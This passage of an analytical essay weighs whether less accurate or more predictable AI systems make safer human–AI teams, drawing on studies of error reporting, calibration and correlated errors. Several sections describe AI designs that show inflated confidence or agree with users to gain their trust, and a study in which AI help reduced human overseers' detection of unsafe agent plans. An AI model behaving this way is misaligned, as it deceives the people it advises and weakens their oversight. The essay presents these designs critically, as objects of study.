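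People also stop reporting if nothing changes. One interviewee complained that a chatbot "apologized but repeats the same answer". Sharma and colleagues built a chatbot interface with features meant to make feedback easier. Twenty people used both this interface and ordinary ChatGPT, and they gave more and higher-quality feedback with the new interface.

An answer can also teach the person who reported the problem. The doctor can improve her mental model of the tool if the developer tells her that a surprising forecast was correct after all. Experiments seldom give people this chance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10. Teams tended to do better in those 10 studies, but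 none of the 74 compared people who learned the answers with people who did not, so something else may explain the difference.

### What developers do not hear about

A developer who receives no complaints cannot tell whether the system has no faults or its users have stopped reporting them. Suppose that users know how often the outputs that surprise them are errors, and report an output only if they think it is more likely wrong than right. Users of system A would report nothing, so it would look flawless despite its 50 errors. Users of system B would report all 95 surprising outputs, 72 of which would be errors that its developer could study and perhaps fix.

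An incident database can miss most automation surprises even if pilots report everything they should. In *Automation surprise*, a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, de Boer and Hurts found that automation surprised each pilot about three times a year. They estimated that each pilot had an occurrence serious enough to report only once every one to three years. By these figures, there are three to nine surprises for each reportable occurrence. Fewer than 10% of the surprises the study reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state, but the harmless ones could still show designers which parts of the automation confuse crews. This matters because de Boer and Hurts blame the surprises on complex systems and displays, not on pilots' mistakes.

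Reports about medical AI are even sparser. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers must report to it, but *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* notes that reporting is optional for doctors and patients. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports linked to a set of 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. Those devices may not be the worst, since their makers may have been more careful about reporting. None of the reports recorded where the event happened, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional.

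The categories in the database describe broken parts better than faulty models. An AI tool may work well on average but badly for one group of patients, or become less accurate as a hospital's patients change. Babic and colleagues argue that neither problem fits the FDA's definition of a "malfunction". A doctor may not notice these problems either, because each wrong prediction could look like an ordinary mistake, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many cases.

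Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA database and safety notices from 18 European countries for reports on 903 AI devices. They found no reports for 826 devices, but 22 of these had been recalled, about half of the 43 recalled devices in the study. Manufacturers can find faults through their own tests, and a search by device name may miss some reports, so users did not necessarily overlook the faults in all 22 devices. Still, a lack of reports in these databases is weak evidence that a device has no faults.

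Missing reports also make faults harder to repair. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked two language models to improve 1,000 chatbot answers that users had criticized. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the user's criticism and 89% with it, while the smaller model's rate rose from 26% to 53%. When only the version written with the criticism had fixed the problem, an automated judge preferred that version in just 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller one's, so developers cannot count on such judges to replace users' reports.

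Another language model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and on these real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human check. The evidence is stronger for errors that the researchers inserted themselves, where the model and the human check agreed much more closely and criticism again helped both models. However, users' comments can be unreliable when developers use them in bulk. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found them noisy as training data.

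### Whether an unfamiliar system gets more reports

People may report more of the errors in a system that usually does what they expect, because its errors stand out. But they may also watch such a system less closely. A doctor who finds a tool strange might check more of its forecasts and so report more of its errors, at least until she gets used to it.

Zheng and colleagues found some evidence for this. Half of their participants answered two questions about their preferences before seeing each plan. These people felt the chatbot understood them better, but spent less time reviewing its plans (an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 for the other half) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52%, compared with 39%). They also named fewer of the errors (30%, compared with 38%), though this difference was not statistically significant.

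The difference between the parts of each plan was clearer. People named the error 23% of the time when it was in a part the chatbot had asked about, and 37% of the time when it was in the part the chatbot had not asked about. A user whose plan followed her wish to install the lock herself apparently had less reason to check the delivery date.

This weakens the case for system B, which depends on a system being able to behave as people expect and still make errors that look odd. If the design that makes correct outputs unsurprising also makes errors look normal, both *f* and *h* will fall. If only half of B's errors surprised people, a surprise would still be a fairly good sign of an error, since 63% of surprises would be errors, but users would have no prompt to report the 40 errors that didn't surprise them.

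However, unfamiliarity does not always make people careful. Some users in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* expected ChatGPT to be very accurate at first and became cautious only after noticing errors, much like the participants in Jones and colleagues' chatbot study.

None of these studies directly tests whether a more explicable system gets more error reports. The alarm experiments varied how often a warning was true, not how well a system's behaviour matched expectations. The plans in Zheng and colleagues' experiment matched what people wanted, which may differ from what they expected the chatbot to do. The medical databases contain too few reports to compare explicable devices with inexplicable ones. A direct test would give two groups the same tool with the same errors, make its correct outputs more surprising for one group, and count the valid reports from each. It would need to run for weeks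 or months, because people may watch a strange system less closely as they get used to it, and may take time to form a habit of dismissing surprises.

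## When a less accurate system makes a safer team

Of the two invented systems compared above, system B gives people a much better signal of error, but it makes 80 errors in 1,000 decisions to system A's 50. Which one is safer depends on how many errors are left once people have corrected what they can. The case for a simpler, less accurate system like B has five premises:

1. Harm follows from the final decision, not from the system's output.
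2. People correct some of a system's errors before acting on them.
3. They correct more errors when those errors stand out or follow a pattern they can learn.
4. Simpler systems have such errors more often than complex ones.
5. The extra corrections outnumber the extra errors.

The last premise is about quantities, so it may be true of one pair of systems and false of another.

### Counting the errors that are left

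As before, *e* is the system's error rate, and *h* and *f* are the shares of its errors and of its correct outputs that surprise the person using it. Let *r* be the chance that she acts on a surprise, *c* the chance that acting fixes an error, and *w* the chance that acting spoils a correct output. If she accepts everything that does not surprise her, then

team error = *e*(1 − *hrc*) + (1 − *e*)*frw*.

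The first part counts the system's errors that she fails to fix, and the second counts the mistakes she adds.

If she checks every surprising output and her checks are perfect (*r* = 1, *c* = 1, *w* = 0), the only errors that remain are those that do not surprise her, which are 10 of System A's 50 and 8 of B's 80. B leaves only two fewer errors in 1,000 decisions, but it needs 95 checks while A needs 230.

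If she has time for only 95 checks, the gap is much wider. With A she checks 95 of the 230 surprising outputs, finds about 17 errors and misses about 33. With B she still misses only 8.

| Surprising outputs she can check | Errors left with A | Errors left with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 80 |
| 25 | 46 | 61 |
| 52 | 41 | 41 |
| 95 | 33 | 8 |
| 230 | 10 | 8 |

A is therefore better for someone who can check fewer than about 52 of 1,000 outputs. B's lead is greatest at 95 checks and almost disappears when they can check every output.

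Real checks are not perfect. Suppose each forecast is a yes or a no, and her second look reaches the right answer 80% of the time. If she checks every surprise, 27 errors remain with B. With A, she fixes 32 errors but spoils 38 correct forecasts, leaving 56 errors, more than if she had accepted all of A's forecasts. Checking A's surprises reduces errors only if she is right more than about 83% of the time. If she is right less than about 56% of the time, she would do best to use A and never override it.

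With 95 checks available, A also makes the safer team if fewer than 58% of B's errors surprise her. If half of them do, she leaves 40 errors with B and 33 with A. A would also be safer if it were accurate enough. At least 8 errors remain with B, so any system that is right more than 99.2% of the time leaves fewer, even if nobody checks anything.

Teaching people how A behaves may be the most practical way to make it the safer choice. If A's correct outputs surprised her as rarely as B's, she would have about 64 surprises to check and would leave 10 errors uncorrected. If 90% of A's errors also surprised her, she would leave 5. Developers should therefore find out whether training users would work before giving up any accuracy.

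### What counts as harm

When a system only gives advice, harm comes from the final decision almost by definition. But the number of wrong decisions is only a rough measure of harm. Even with unlimited time for checks, B would do more harm than A if its 8 remaining errors were, on average, more than 25% worse than A's 10.

It also matters whether an error is a false positive or a false negative. Enrolling a patient who would have stayed well wastes money, while leaving out one who needed help may put him back in hospital. A less accurate system can therefore be safer if it makes more of the first error and fewer of the second. Errors were also unequal for the annotators Xu and colleagues studied, who could correct false marks more quickly than missing ones.

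The formula also leaves out the time that checks take. A doctor who looks again at 230 forecasts has less time for other patients.

### Whether people correct the errors they meet

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well they performed together. To compare results across different tasks, the meta-analysis expresses differences in performance in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' *g*.

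People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better. The team beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one experiment show the difference. In each, the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

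| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In the bird task, people must have corrected well over half of the AI's errors. In the review task, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, though the meta-analysis could not test this.

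Newer systems have not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but teams again did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because researchers had also tested the AI alone in only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons.

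Neither meta-analysis refutes the case for a system like B, because that case rests on comparing one team with another rather than with an AI working alone. The comparison between teams is the relevant one where the law or professional rules require a person to decide. Otherwise, anyone who proposes a less accurate system for the sake of the team should first check whether the more accurate one would do better alone than the team would.

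### Whether people correct more when errors stand out

The CAJA game supports this premise, since players did better when Marvin's errors followed one simple rule. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* adds evidence from 225 people who worked on detecting fake reviews and classifying satellite images and birds, apparently in the same experiment that included the two tasks above. Some read short descriptions of how accurate the AI was on particular kinds of case, which helped them identify its failures and rely on it more where it was more accurate.

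The 2024 meta-analysis seems to be evidence against this. Many of its experiments gave people an explanation of the AI's output or a figure for its confidence, either of which should help them spot errors. On average, neither significantly affected team performance. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but this was an exploratory comparison between different studies, so other differences between those studies may account for the result.

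Both findings are compatible with the premise, because an explanation or a confidence figure may fail to make errors stand out. When explanations fail to do this, the reason is their fluency, but the reason is less obvious for confidence figures. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the forecasts it makes with 80% confidence are correct. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews user studies in which better-calibrated confidence did not lead to better decisions.

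In the theoretical explanation they cite, people often have information the system lacks. Suppose the readmission tool assigns 80% confidence to each of its forecasts for 100 patients, and 80 are right. The doctor knows that 25 of these patients do not take their tablets. The tool's forecasts are correct for 10 of those 25 (40%) and for 70 of the other 75 (93%). Its confidence matches its accuracy on average but is too high for the first group and too low for the second, so it doesn't help her decide which forecasts to override. To help her, it would have to match the tool's accuracy at each level of her own confidence.

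Nalisnick and colleagues show that a similar problem arises when a program decides which cases to give to the person and which to the AI. The program has to work out where each is better. This becomes harder as the person becomes more expert, and impossible to do fully when she relies on information that the program cannot observe. Software may therefore be unable to flag the errors that a doctor is best placed to catch.

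Making a system's doubts more visible can do harm if people react to them too strongly. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) recorded how people changed their answers after seeing advice on four tasks, including dating paintings and detecting sarcasm. The advice was right about 80% of the time. The researchers trained a model to predict these changes and used it to adjust the confidence shown to new participants. People made better final decisions when the advice looked more confident than it should have. The researchers accept that this misleads users and say the method is unsuitable for practical use.

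### Whether simpler systems fail in more recognizable ways

This premise has the least support. The closest evidence concerns the size of language models, which is only loosely related to simplicity. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 judgements, trained a program to imitate those judgements, and used the program to test how well people's expectations would match the actual performance of eight language models.

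The paper gives an example of how a more capable model can do worse. One model can do only arithmetic. Another is right wherever the first one is and can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics, while a user of the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic. The more capable model then answers a larger share of its users' questions incorrectly.

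The measured effect was tiny. For a user who would rely on a model she thought more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.57 out of 1. For a user who required 99%, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392. These models are old, and the test used predicted beliefs, not the decisions of real users. Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable model can be harder to judge, but they give little reason to expect a large benefit from choosing a smaller one.

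The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that readable models often predict as well as complex ones, at least when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure. If she is right, a hospital often doesn't have to accept lower accuracy to get a readable model.

Results in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* fit her view. On four real datasets about credit, reoffending and hospital deaths, the accuracy of a linear model, which adds up weighted features, was within half a percentage point of a small neural network's. On two artificial datasets, the network was right every time, while the linear model was right 86% and 88.5% of the time. A simpler model can evidently be less accurate when the pattern in the data is complicated.

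The hospital comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 13% of the patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would be right 87% of the time, and both models scored 88%. The linear model for that task also used 714 features, so it was not simple.

A simple model may also behave oddly. Suppose a scoring sheet adds two points for patients aged 65 or over. A patient's forecast could then change on his 65th birthday, although his health has not changed. The pneumonia rule about asthma was short and easy to read, but it contradicted what doctors knew.

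More generally, a system's errors depend on the world as well as on the system. A short rule applied to a complicated disease will fail wherever the disease departs from the rule, and those failures may follow no pattern that a doctor could learn. But if a model of apartment prices ignores the number of bedrooms, a buyer can expect it to be wrong about apartments with unusually few. She can predict this because the model leaves out something she knows is important, and a large model could have the same kind of gap.

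Developers therefore need to look for recognizable errors directly, since they cannot assume that a simple system will have them.

### Training a system for the team

The remaining premise is that the extra corrections outnumber the extra errors. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* examines this trade-off by training models to benefit the team rather than to maximize their own accuracy. In its set-up, a system recommends an answer with confidence *p*, and a person either accepts it or solves the case herself. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −β. If she solves the case herself, she is right with probability *a*, and λ is subtracted from the score for her effort.

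If *p* is accurate, accepting the recommendation earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)β = (1 + β)*p* − β,

and solving the case earns

(1 + β)*a* − β − λ.

Accepting is at least as good when

*p* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β).

Suppose a person is never wrong, but solving a case herself uses up half the reward for a correct decision (*a* = 1, λ = 0.5, β = 1). She should accept any recommendation with at least 75% confidence. If the penalty for a mistake is five times the reward for a correct decision, the threshold rises to 92%. If instead she is right only 80% of the time and β is still 1, the threshold falls to 55%.

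When the system's confidence is below the threshold, the user ignores its recommendation, so its accuracy on those cases makes no difference to the team, but ordinary training still counts errors on them. Bansal and colleagues instead trained models to maximize the team's expected payoff, starting from the most accurate model they had. The retrained models were generally less accurate on doubtful cases but made more recommendations that were both confident and correct.

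The table gives results for linear models with *a* = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1. The expected payoff of an accepted recommendation depends on the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. The actual payoff, which the paper calls empirical utility, depends only on whether the recommendation was right.

| Data | Accuracy | Expected payoff | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
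| Credit (German) | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Hospital deaths | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Artificial: two moons | 88.5% → 86.5% | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
| Artificial: Scenario1 | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |

Expected payoff rose on five of the six datasets even though accuracy fell on all of them. But actual payoff fell on all four real datasets, with the neural networks too. Only Scenario1, which the researchers designed to illustrate their idea, showed a clear gain in both expected and actual payoff.

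The two measures can diverge because a model can raise its expected payoff by becoming more confident. With β = 1, a correct recommendation made with 80% confidence scores 0.6 on expected payoff. The same recommendation made with 99% confidence scores 0.98, although the decision is no better. On simplified data with two features, the researchers searched exhaustively for linear models with a higher actual payoff. They found some, but the best improvement on new cases from the real datasets was 0.007.

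On the FICO and reoffending data, retraining also raised the expected payoff only to 0.5, which is exactly what the person gets by solving every case herself. The FICO model had learned to be uncertain about every case, so she never accepted its advice. Retraining had improved the expected payoff by taking the AI out of the decision. Her actual payoff had been higher with the original model.

The gains were usually smaller when mistakes carried heavier penalties, and serious mistakes are the main concern in safety. On the hospital data, the gain in expected payoff was 0.066 when the penalty for a mistake equaled the reward for a correct decision, and zero when the penalty was five times the reward. On the German credit data, however, the gains were larger at higher penalties.

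All these results come from simulations in which the person always makes the choice with the higher expected payoff, believes the system's stated confidence and is equally good at every case. Later work models users more realistically. In the model by Amin and colleagues, for example, disagreement reduces reliance.

### Experiments with real people

In *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, Mahmood, Lu and Yin tested a less accurate AI on real users. Participants identified what was in photographs. Half the photographs showed easily recognized things, such as golf balls and churches, and half showed five kinds of dog that people find hard to tell apart.

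One group had help from a standard AI. The other had an AI whose training gave more weight to pictures that people were unsure about. The researchers had identified those pictures by asking 206 other people to classify some of the pictures and measuring how often they agreed. The main experiment had 130 attentive participants.

| | People alone | Standard AI alone | Team with standard AI | Retrained AI alone | Team with retrained AI |
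|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy objects | 86% | 86% | 82% | 63% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 55% | 71% | 64% |
| All pictures | 66% | 73% | 68% | 67% | 75% |

The retrained AI was six percentage points less accurate than the original, but the team using it was seven points more accurate. The AI misidentified 37% of the easy objects, while its users misidentified only 14%. People can easily see that a golf ball is not a church, so they noticed and corrected many of these errors.

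The dogs improved the result for a different reason, which is that the retrained AI was more accurate on them. People still did worse there than the AI did alone. The team's gain therefore came mostly from moving the AI's errors from cases where people needed help to cases where they did not. The paper's table marks the four-point gain on the easy objects as statistically significant, but its text calls the gain insignificant.

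Mahmood and colleagues stopped training both AIs early because a fully trained model would have been so accurate that people could have added little. A hospital choosing between real systems would have no reason to do this. The retrained AI was also no simpler than the standard one, since both used the same type of neural network. The experiment is good evidence that a less accurate system can make a better team, but it does not show that making a system simpler improves the team.

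A weaker system might also help by keeping people alert. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a person who can check a case, at a cost *C*, and be certain of the right answer. She checks only when her chance of error would otherwise exceed *C*. If the AI is useless, she checks everything and makes no mistakes. As it improves, she starts to accept some recommendations and makes some errors. If it becomes perfect, the errors disappear again. Her accuracy is therefore lowest when the AI is between useless and perfect, though with *C* = 0.1 she never accepts a recommendation with more than a 10% chance of error.

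To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications for mathematical ability. Recruiters with a lower-quality AI spent more time on each application, followed the AI less automatically and judged the candidates more accurately than those with a higher-quality one.

The difference in accuracy between the two teams was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The weaker AI was 75% accurate by itself and the better one 85%, so a firm that used the better AI without recruiters would have made far fewer mistakes than either team. Collins also points out that recruiters were told one system had performed "very well" and the other just "well", which may have affected how hard they worked. He doubts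 that the difference in accuracy would replicate.

A more capable AI can also mislead people who count the same evidence twice. If the doctor and the readmission tool both relied on the same blood test, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that when people overlook this, a stronger AI can make them less accurate if enough of its evidence overlaps with theirs.

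Their formulas imply that this effect is modest when the person gives the AI's evidence full weight. Suppose she would be right 84.1% of the time alone and already has 80% of the AI's evidence. As the AI improves from useless to about 68% accurate, her accuracy falls to about 83.5%. Any further improvement in the AI raises her accuracy. Double counting is therefore hardly a reason to make a good AI less accurate, though it is a reason to avoid one that adds little to what its user knows.

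### Where the argument fails

The argument depends on someone being able to act on a surprise. If the driver of a partly automated car has no time to react before the car brakes, *r* is zero and the team's error rate equals the system's error rate. The more accurate system is then safer, provided its errors are no more serious.

Nobody inside a driverless taxi supervises it, so an error that a passenger would recognize at once does as much harm as one that nobody would notice. Predictable behaviour can still prevent accidents, because pedestrians and other drivers may be able to keep out of the way. But they often have very little time to react to the car's movements, and few will have learned when it is likely to fail.

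The argument also fails when the person is much worse at the task than the system. Her corrections then spoil more answers than they fix, as with the fake hotel reviews, and making the system's errors stand out does not help her if she cannot tell a surprising error from a surprising correct answer. Kong and colleagues found signs of this in data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points overall, but they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and GPT-4o alone did better than people using it.

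In a simulation, weighting GPT-4o's evidence correctly raised the team's accuracy by about 2.6 points, while the same correction barely changed accuracy with the smaller model. Developers would do better to help users like these rely on the stronger system than to replace it with a weaker one whose errors they could recognize.

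## What is lost when a system conforms to expectations

If the doctor could predict every forecast of the readmission tool by judging the patient herself, she would have no reason to consult it. A forecast can improve her decision only if it is right and differs from her own forecast. A system that always does what people expect therefore adds little to what they know and repeats their mistakes, which is the main objection to explicable systems.

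How far the objection applies depends on what people expect. A passenger loses nothing when a car signals early to suit her. A doctor who has learned that the tool overestimates the risk for heart-failure patients expects forecasts she disagrees with, so the tool can meet her expectations even when its forecasts differ from her own judgment. But people often expect a system to choose as they would, as participants did when He and colleagues asked them to predict GPT-4o's choices. In that case, the system can meet their expectations only by agreeing with them.

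Agreement also hides errors, because the doctor is not surprised when the system makes a mistake she would have made too. The shared mistake may even make her more confident, as false confirmation did with the pathologists.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose that the doctor and the tool are each right about 80% of 1,000 patients. How much the tool can help her depends on whether they are wrong about the same ones. The correlation ρ between their errors measures this. It is 1 if they always err together and 0 if their errors are unrelated. With error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, the share of cases that both get wrong is

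*e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)),

which here is 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Disagreements | Team accuracy if she always picks the right answer in a disagreement | Team accuracy if she picks it 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 160 | 88% | 83% |
| 0 | 40 | 320 | 96% | 86% |
| −0.25 (the lowest possible) | 0 | 400 | 100% | 88% |

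A tool that always agrees with the doctor belongs in the top row, where it cannot help her however well she uses it. In the other rows, it helps only if she can tell which of them is right when they disagree. If she chose at random in those cases, she would be right 80% of the time in every row.

### When a team can beat its better member

A person working with an AI that is better than she is can easily improve on her unaided results by following it. Steyvers and Kumar therefore find it more interesting when a team also beats the AI. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tried to work out how correlated the person's and the AI's errors can be while still allowing this. They consider every rule that combines the two answers using each member's confidence, such as taking the more confident answer. Their theorem states that some such rule can beat the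 better member if and only if the correlation of errors is below a threshold, ρ*. The theorem does not cover discussion, in which the members might reach an answer that neither had at first.

The threshold ρ* is less certain than it appears in the theorem. The paper gives an explicit formula only for members who are barely better than chance, where ρ* roughly equals their accuracy. It illustrates the result with two members who are 80% accurate and a threshold of 0.8. At that accuracy, however, the full formula gives 3.2, which no correlation can reach.

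A step in the proof leads to a more dependable version. When two members disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so to beat its better member the team must choose correctly in more of these disagreements than that member does. Two equally accurate members are each right in half of them, so a team that chooses even slightly better than a coin toss gains something, unless the members' errors overlap completely. A strict threshold below 1 therefore seems wrong for equally accurate members.

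Improving on a team member who is clearly better is much harder. Suppose that the tool is right 90% of the time and the doctor 70%. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree about 340 patients in 1,000, and the tool is right in 270 of those cases. For the team to be more accurate than the tool, she has to choose the right answer in more than 79% of the disagreements. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, she is right and the tool wrong for only 29 patients, and the threshold rises to 89%. At a correlation of about 0.51, she is wrong whenever the tool is, so no way of choosing between their answers can improve on the tool.

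Guo and colleagues tested their theory on 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI model, using pictures and human judgements from *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022). In pairs below the threshold, combining the two answers gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over the better member. In pairs above it, the gain was 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that overlap limits what a team can gain, whether or not the limit is sharp. However, a formula combined the answers, so the test does not show what people would have done with the same advice.

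People also have to decide how far to rely on an AI whose quality they do not know. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a forecaster in this position can adjust her forecast slightly towards the AI's and be sure of improving on average, if two things hold: the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum association with the truth, and its errors are unrelated or negatively correlated with hers. If the errors are positively correlated, she can be sure of improving only when

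γ < δ × *n*,

where γ is the largest covariance (a measure of how far two quantities vary together) that their errors might have, δ is the smallest that the AI's forecasts and the truth might have, and *n* is the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is noise. If δ is 0.5 and 40% of the variation is noise, she can tolerate a γ of up to 0.2. If only 10% is noise, the limit is 0.05. A good forecaster therefore needs an AI that makes very different mistakes from hers.

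Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on real forecasting and social-science questions. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

### How assistance can make errors overlap

People and AI can come to make more of the same errors even if nobody designs the AI to conform, because people may move towards its answers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Groups of three people, deciding by plurality, were right 62.5% of the time, and the language model Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Someone who always knew whether to believe the group or Sonnet would have been right 78.0% of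 the time. People's errors were less correlated with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60), so a human opinion added more than a second model's would have.

Other groups saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 61.7%. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for people without help. People who had a different kind of help, from Gemini, were also less accurate on detailed plans that were unsafe. Their accuracy was 81.2% or 84.9%, compared with 89.7% without help.

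Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not show that the help caused the difference. If it did, it prevented many of the corrections that human overseers are there to make, while overall accuracy barely changed. Anyone evaluating such help should therefore separately measure how people do on the cases the AI gets wrong.

### An AI that agrees when the person is confident

An AI has to contradict people to correct them, but doing so may lose their trust. In February 2026, Amin and colleagues proposed addressing this by training two models and switching between them. One learns to reproduce people's answers in cases where they are confident, and the other learns the right answers in cases where they are unsure. For each new case, the system shows the recommendation of whichever model has higher confidence, so it does not need information about the person's confidence.

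The proposal relies on the user model described earlier, in which a person keeps her own answer when she is confident. When she is unsure, she follows the AI less often the more it has contradicted her confident answers. Agreeing with her in confident cases therefore does no harm, because she would have ignored the advice anyway, and it makes her more likely to accept help when she is unsure. Amin and colleagues show that the proposal's advantage over a single model is greatest when confident and unsure cases are about equally common, the two models differ a great deal, and people are usually right when they are confident.

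They tested the idea on the photographs of everyday objects and dogs from Mahmood and colleagues' experiment. The simulated people alone were right 65.1% of the time.

| AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained only to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained only to correct | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
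| Switching between the two | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The paper reports a relative gain of up to 9% over the standard AI, which is a difference of six percentage points. The team did worse with the AI trained only to agree than people did alone, which supports the main objection. The simulated users trusted this AI, so they also followed it on difficult pictures, where its training had taught it little.

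Some of the gain from switching may be unrelated to trust. The combined system was almost 13 points more accurate than the standard AI, whose training the researchers had stopped early to leave room for human contributions. A single model as accurate as the combined system might have helped the team as much. The combined system would also have scored more than seven points higher without its users.

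The users of these systems were all simulated. People labelled 500 pictures in a pilot study, and their 4,644 answers were used to simulate how others would classify the rest and how confident they would be. The rule linking disagreement to trust was an assumption, so the results show what would happen if people behaved that way.

The user model also leaves out the case where a surprise could help most, when someone is confident and wrong. The simulated user never changes her mind then, so the system loses nothing by agreeing with her. A real doctor might reconsider if the tool disagreed, and become more certain if it agreed. She might also feel deceived on learning that it had been trained to agree with her, as with other systems that conform to a false belief.

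### When the experts were wrong

Physicists had an unusual chance to see what they would have lost if an AI had matched their expectations. Experts supplied 50 unpublished research problems, with solutions, for *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49.

At first Astra's score looked lower, because several more of its answers differed from the experts' solutions. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in those solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution, so most of its apparent mistakes were the experts' own. An AI trained to reproduce the original solutions would have learned those mistakes, and nobody would have had a reason to look for them.

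The same policy of doubting the experts would have worked badly with a weaker system. An agent using GLM 5.3 solved only 21 of the problems. An expert would have easily spotted some of the weaker agents' errors, such as when Gemini and GLM applied formulas for five dimensions to a four-dimensional problem. How seriously to take a surprising answer depends on how often the system is right, and people learned how often Astra was right partly by investigating its surprising answers.

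Disagreement with Astra could reveal an expert's mistake only if Astra had not made the same one. If both had made it, their answers would have matched and the problem would have counted as solved.

### Checking an answer instead of expecting it

The physicists could investigate because they had time and could redo the calculations. This suggests that AI systems do not need to be explicable, in the sense of producing what people expect, if people can check their outputs.

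The clearest examples come from mathematics. The best possible method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^ω steps, and for decades nobody knew the value of ω. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed "extreme confidence" that it was 2. In November 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that it is 9/4. Experts had also been wrong about multiplying whole numbers. One method multiplies two *n*-digit numbers in about *n* log *n* steps, and one of its inventors told CNRS News that a faster method would probably never be found, "barring a major surprise". OpenAI published a faster one in October 2026.

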